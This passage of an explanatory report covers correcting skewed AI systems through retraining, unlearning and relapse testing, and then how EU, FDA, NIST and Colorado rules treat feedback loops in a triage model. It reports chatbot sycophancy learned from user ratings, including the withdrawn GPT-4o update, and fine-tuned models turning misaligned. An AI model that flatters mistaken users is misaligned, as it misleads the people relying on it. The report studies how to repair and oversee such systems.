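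Corrective training doesn't simply undo harmful training, even when repeated. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated the two on Llama 3.1 for five rounds. Neither reversed the other, even when the corrective data were the harmful data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The model also became modestly less useful. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that earlier alignment leaves a hidden trace, so a model regains that alignment faster when trained on similar data again. If an unwanted preference leaves the same kind of trace, a corrected chatbot could regain that preference faster than it first learned it.

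Shorter training may reduce the need for correction. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, but when training stopped after 8 steps, the model stayed aligned and kept what it had learned about the task. In harder cases, stopping early gave up 13% to 25% of the progress on the task. A team that retrains should therefore test the model several times during training and keep the earliest version that is good enough.

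All these experiments trained models on fixed datasets, so none shows how much corrective data it would take to remove sycophancy that a chatbot had learned from live ratings.

### Removing the influence of particular data

If the team has identified the bad data, the ideal correction is a model trained without it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to produce such a model without full retraining. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that the term should apply only when the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. Many benchmarks instead reward models that only stop giving the forbidden answers.

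Retraining is the surest method, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says it takes too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters or more. One alternative is to split the data into parts before training, so that removing an example means retraining only the component trained on it. With 20 equal parts, this would take about a twentieth of the computation. But the developer has to plan for it before training, as with saving intermediate versions.

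Cheaper methods usually work from the unwanted data alone, for example by running training in reverse on them. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show why this can't work in general. Suppose two models have learned from the same datasets in different orders. Retraining without the bad data sets a single target for both, but reverse training pushes them apart. For a simple linear model, the difference between their parameters after $t$ steps is

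$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\, \Delta\theta_0$$

where $\Delta\theta_0$ is the initial difference and $M$ depends on the unwanted data and the step size. If a step increases the difference in some direction by 5%, fifty steps make it about 11 times as large. At most one of the models can then stay close to the target.

Yu and colleagues also tested five language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then tried to remove one of the datasets. For the two largest models, the effect of removal on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Removal was almost always slowest when the model had just learned the data, so a team that catches a bad update quickly is probably better off with a rollback, which loses little at that point.

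In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two phrasings of each unsafe answer and then tried to remove one. The other also became less likely in only two of six training orders. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) similarly reports that most unlearning methods fail to remove influence that remains through similar examples. Deleting one flattering conversation would do little if thousands like it stayed in the data.

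A team correcting biased feedback also rarely knows every bad example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines the task as undoing the damage when only a small part of the corrupted data is known. *Delta-Influence* (2024) made progress on deliberate attacks by tracing abnormal behaviour to the responsible data, sometimes from a single affected test case, and retraining without that data. But according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse when developers have identified less than 80% of the corrupted data. Identifying that much would be especially hard with a shared taste for flattery, because nobody can tell which of the 6,000 people who chose the flattering medical answer would otherwise have chosen the accurate one.

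### Lasting effects of early data

Even good new feedback may have less effect on a model that has already learned a great deal. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents tend to rely too much on their first experiences and ignore useful evidence that comes later. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved its performance on video games and simulated control tasks. A team using this remedy on a skewed system would have to repair the stored data first, or the system could learn the skew from it again.

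A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle many times. After each cycle, they tested how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh.

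The researchers estimated when the decline begins from the number of parameters $P$:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ counts blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77% but doesn't prevent it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, though this is far outside the range the researchers tested. The three smallest models also declined when they learned all eight languages together, so abrupt changes in the data are not the only cause.

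The measured effect was fairly small, and learning a language is different from unlearning flattery. Still, a developer who updates the same model for years should occasionally check how much new data it needs to learn a standard task. If that amount keeps rising, training a successor from an earlier version may work better than another correction.

### Testing the repair and restarting

The repaired model should pass the original reference set and a fresh one that the team didn't use to choose the repair. Some test cases should closely resemble the faulty training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour remained in such cases. Others should come from quite different contexts, because sound corrective data can cause new faults. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, then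 tested them where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

The team also has to test for relapse, because a model can pass every test on release day and still be learning from a biased signal. Suppose a repair cuts the reward gap for agreement from 0.405 to 0.1 points, and the chatbot restarts at 30% agreement. After ten rounds at $\beta = 1$, it would agree with 54% of mistaken users. Before restarting live updates, the team can run several rounds on a private copy to see whether agreement rises. It can then resume with weaker optimisation pressure and more frequent tests, and keep the repaired version for comparison and as a safe fallback.

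## What do laws and regulators require?

A company that finds a skew in its system can usually decide how to measure and repair it. The European Union has a law that deals specifically with feedback loops, but developers don't have to follow it yet. In the United States, makers of medical software can have future updates authorised in advance, and the main federal guidance on bias is voluntary.

To compare the rules, suppose a company sells a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency and retrains it every month on hospital records. Patients rated urgent get prompt and thorough tests, so doctors find most of the serious illness among them. Some patients rated non-urgent go home with a serious illness that is never diagnosed or recorded. If the model underrates the urgency of one group's cases, its next version may learn that people in this group are seldom seriously ill.

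### The EU rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. The triage model would probably count as high-risk on two grounds. Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and Annex I covers products, such as medical devices, that already fall under EU safety law.

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the rule on feedback loops in paragraph 4, which applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any remaining loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article doesn't name any measures. For the triage model, one would be to follow up a random sample of patients rated as non-urgent, so that missed diagnoses enter the training data.

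It is less clear which systems "continue to learn". *Recital 128*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, describes them as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A company whose staff retrain the model and approve each monthly version could argue that its system doesn't adapt automatically, although the feedback loop would be just as strong.

### When the duties begin

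Developers originally had to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, and a year later for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation gives no separate date for a system that falls under both annexes, so the triage company would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

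Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation doesn't specify whether monthly retraining counts as a change in design. If it does, a triage model first sold to private hospitals in early 2027 could lose its exemption.

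### Monitoring and later changes

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires developers to monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime. They must actively collect and analyse data on its performance, use the data to judge whether it still complies with the Act, and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Each developer sets out its methods in a monitoring plan. The article doesn't specify how often to monitor or which metrics to use. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. An earlier version of the Act provided for a binding template, but the 2026 amendment removed it to give developers more flexibility.

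Developers must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Recital 155* includes deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights among these. The authorities might therefore hear quickly about a single fatal triage error, but they might not hear about a slow rise in missed diagnoses, because no individual case would reveal it.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system needs another after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

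Monthly retraining needs no new assessment if the developer planned for it at the start and every version stays within the limits the developer set. Using a model assessed for adults to triage children would probably require a new assessment. CERRE describes a less clear case, in which an employer routinely retrains a hiring model on the last twelve months of applications and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. If a hospital makes a substantial modification, it takes over the developer's legal duties, and the developer must give it the necessary information and technical access.

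Even a planned update to one model can cause problems in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second model sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's risk scores. An update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what the scores mean, so the second model may perform worse although nobody has altered it. The duty to monitor interactions matters because it is possible that neither model, judged separately, has undergone a substantial modification.

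### Planned updates to medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a comparable arrangement for medical devices. Makers normally need a new authorisation before they change a device significantly. With a predetermined change control plan, they can get future changes authorised together with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

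The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The methods cover how the maker will collect data, retrain the device, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, release updates and monitor them in use. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can introduce the changes described in the plan without another submission.

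The triage company could propose a plan to retrain the model every month and test each version on past cases that independent doctors have graded. It might release a new version only if that version recognises at least 88% of serious cases in every patient group, and otherwise keep the old one. The plan would not cover lowering the pass mark or extending the model to children, so the company would have to check whether either change needed a new authorisation.

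A device with an authorised plan doesn't necessarily learn from live feedback. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the AI software it had authorised so far typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A maker can use a plan simply to replace one locked version with another. The triage model would work this way if its parameters stayed fixed between monthly releases.

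### Voluntary guidance and state law

NIST's guidance on bias is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI system. In it, Schwartz and colleagues distinguish biases rooted in institutions, in data and algorithms, and in human judgment. They recommend examining how people use a system as well as its data and code. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, asks organisations to assign responsibility for risks, study the setting in which a system will operate, measure its performance and fairness, and act on the results. It also asks them to keep monitoring the system after release, give users a way to report problems and appeal against decisions, and be able to switch the system off. It doesn't specify what level of performance or fairness is acceptable.

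Colorado's 2024 AI law would have made some of these steps compulsory. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and carry out yearly impact assessments, but the state replaced the law before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

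ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law also covers healthcare organisations, and neither developers nor the organisations that use their systems can shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. A Colorado hospital could therefore still face a discrimination claim over its triage model, but this law wouldn't require it to test the model for discrimination every year.

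In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC criticises the loss of what it calls important safety and testing requirements. Critics of the old law had argued that its duties would stifle innovation. Neither side can point to results, because the old law never applied. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits, but only for automated hiring and promotion tools.

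### The triage model under each set of rules

| Rules | Who measures | What and when | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The company, partly with data from hospitals | Accuracy, continued compliance and the effects of feedback loops, at intervals set in its monitoring plan | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose |
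| FDA change control plan | The company | The tests in the plan, before each monthly release, and monitoring afterwards | A significant change that the plan doesn't cover |
| NIST guidance | Any organisation that adopts it | Performance and fairness, at intervals it chooses | Nothing, because the guidance is voluntary |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | No regular discrimination test required | Records and disclosures instead of tests | No scheduled review, but the attorney general can enforce the law |

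Under all of these rules, much depends on which measurements the company chooses. Suppose two patient groups each have 100 serious cases a month, and the model rates 90 of them as urgent in the first group and 80 in the second. Half of the patients it misses never return, so the hospital records only 95 serious cases in the first group and 90 in the second. The model then appears to have caught about 95% and 89% of them. The measured gap is about 6 percentage points instead of the true 10, so the model would pass under a plan that allowed a gap of up to 8.

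Even with complete records, the company couldn't reliably compare the two groups using a single month of cases. If the model caught 90% of serious cases in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 percentage points in about one month in five. With six months of cases, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time, but by then the company would have released several newer versions. Testing each version on a large set of past cases avoids the delay. The company should compare the results with those of a fixed early version, so that small monthly declines don't add up unnoticed.

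### Criticisms and replies

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 of the Act and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. One difficulty is clear from Article 15 itself, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they choose the level themselves.

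The usual objection to numerical thresholds is that no single number would suit both triage and exam marking. CERRE supports them where they are feasible, because they would make the rules more predictable, but warns that they shouldn't favour particular technologies. A reasonable compromise is for developers to propose limits and someone else to check them, as the FDA does when it reviews a change control plan. The EU would often lack that outside check, because under Article 43 developers assess most Annex III systems themselves. The triage model would instead go through the procedure for medical devices, which often includes an outside check.

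Without an outside check, developers have an incentive to write broad plans. CERRE points out that they can choose strategically how much their first assessment covers. A company that allows for large performance shifts from the start will seldom need a new assessment.

Monitoring also relies heavily on the company's own data. EU authorities have powers to check these data, and the 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office similar powers over many chatbots. The Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint independent experts and order the company to give it access to a system. These powers are a good safeguard against companies hiding bad results, but inspectors can't find missed diagnoses that nobody recorded. They would have to require the company to collect better data, for example through random follow-up.

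To compare groups, a company also needs to know who belongs to them, but EU data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity. The amendment allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. It mentions feedback loops as a particular reason. The permission doesn't require anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

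General chatbots are the largest gap in the EU rules. A chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it, so Article 15(4) would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update even if it had applied at the time. The test for a substantial modification doesn't suit chatbots either. It compares a system with the version that passed the first assessment, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no such version. If a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a chatbot, it becomes the developer of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the same applies if its staff just ask the chatbot to compare a few candidates.

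CERRE replies that a low threshold could make many ordinary users count legally as developers of high-risk systems, which would undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risks. Its paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties, although CERRE says its work is independent. The argument is convincing for a company whose staff use a chatbot to summarise documents, but less so for the chatbot's developer, who can measure sycophancy across all conversations and is the only one able to retrain the model. The Act gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, but these don't include the feedback-loop rule. Developers' own release rules, such as those OpenAI adopted after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, therefore still largely determine whether a sycophantic chatbot goes on sale.
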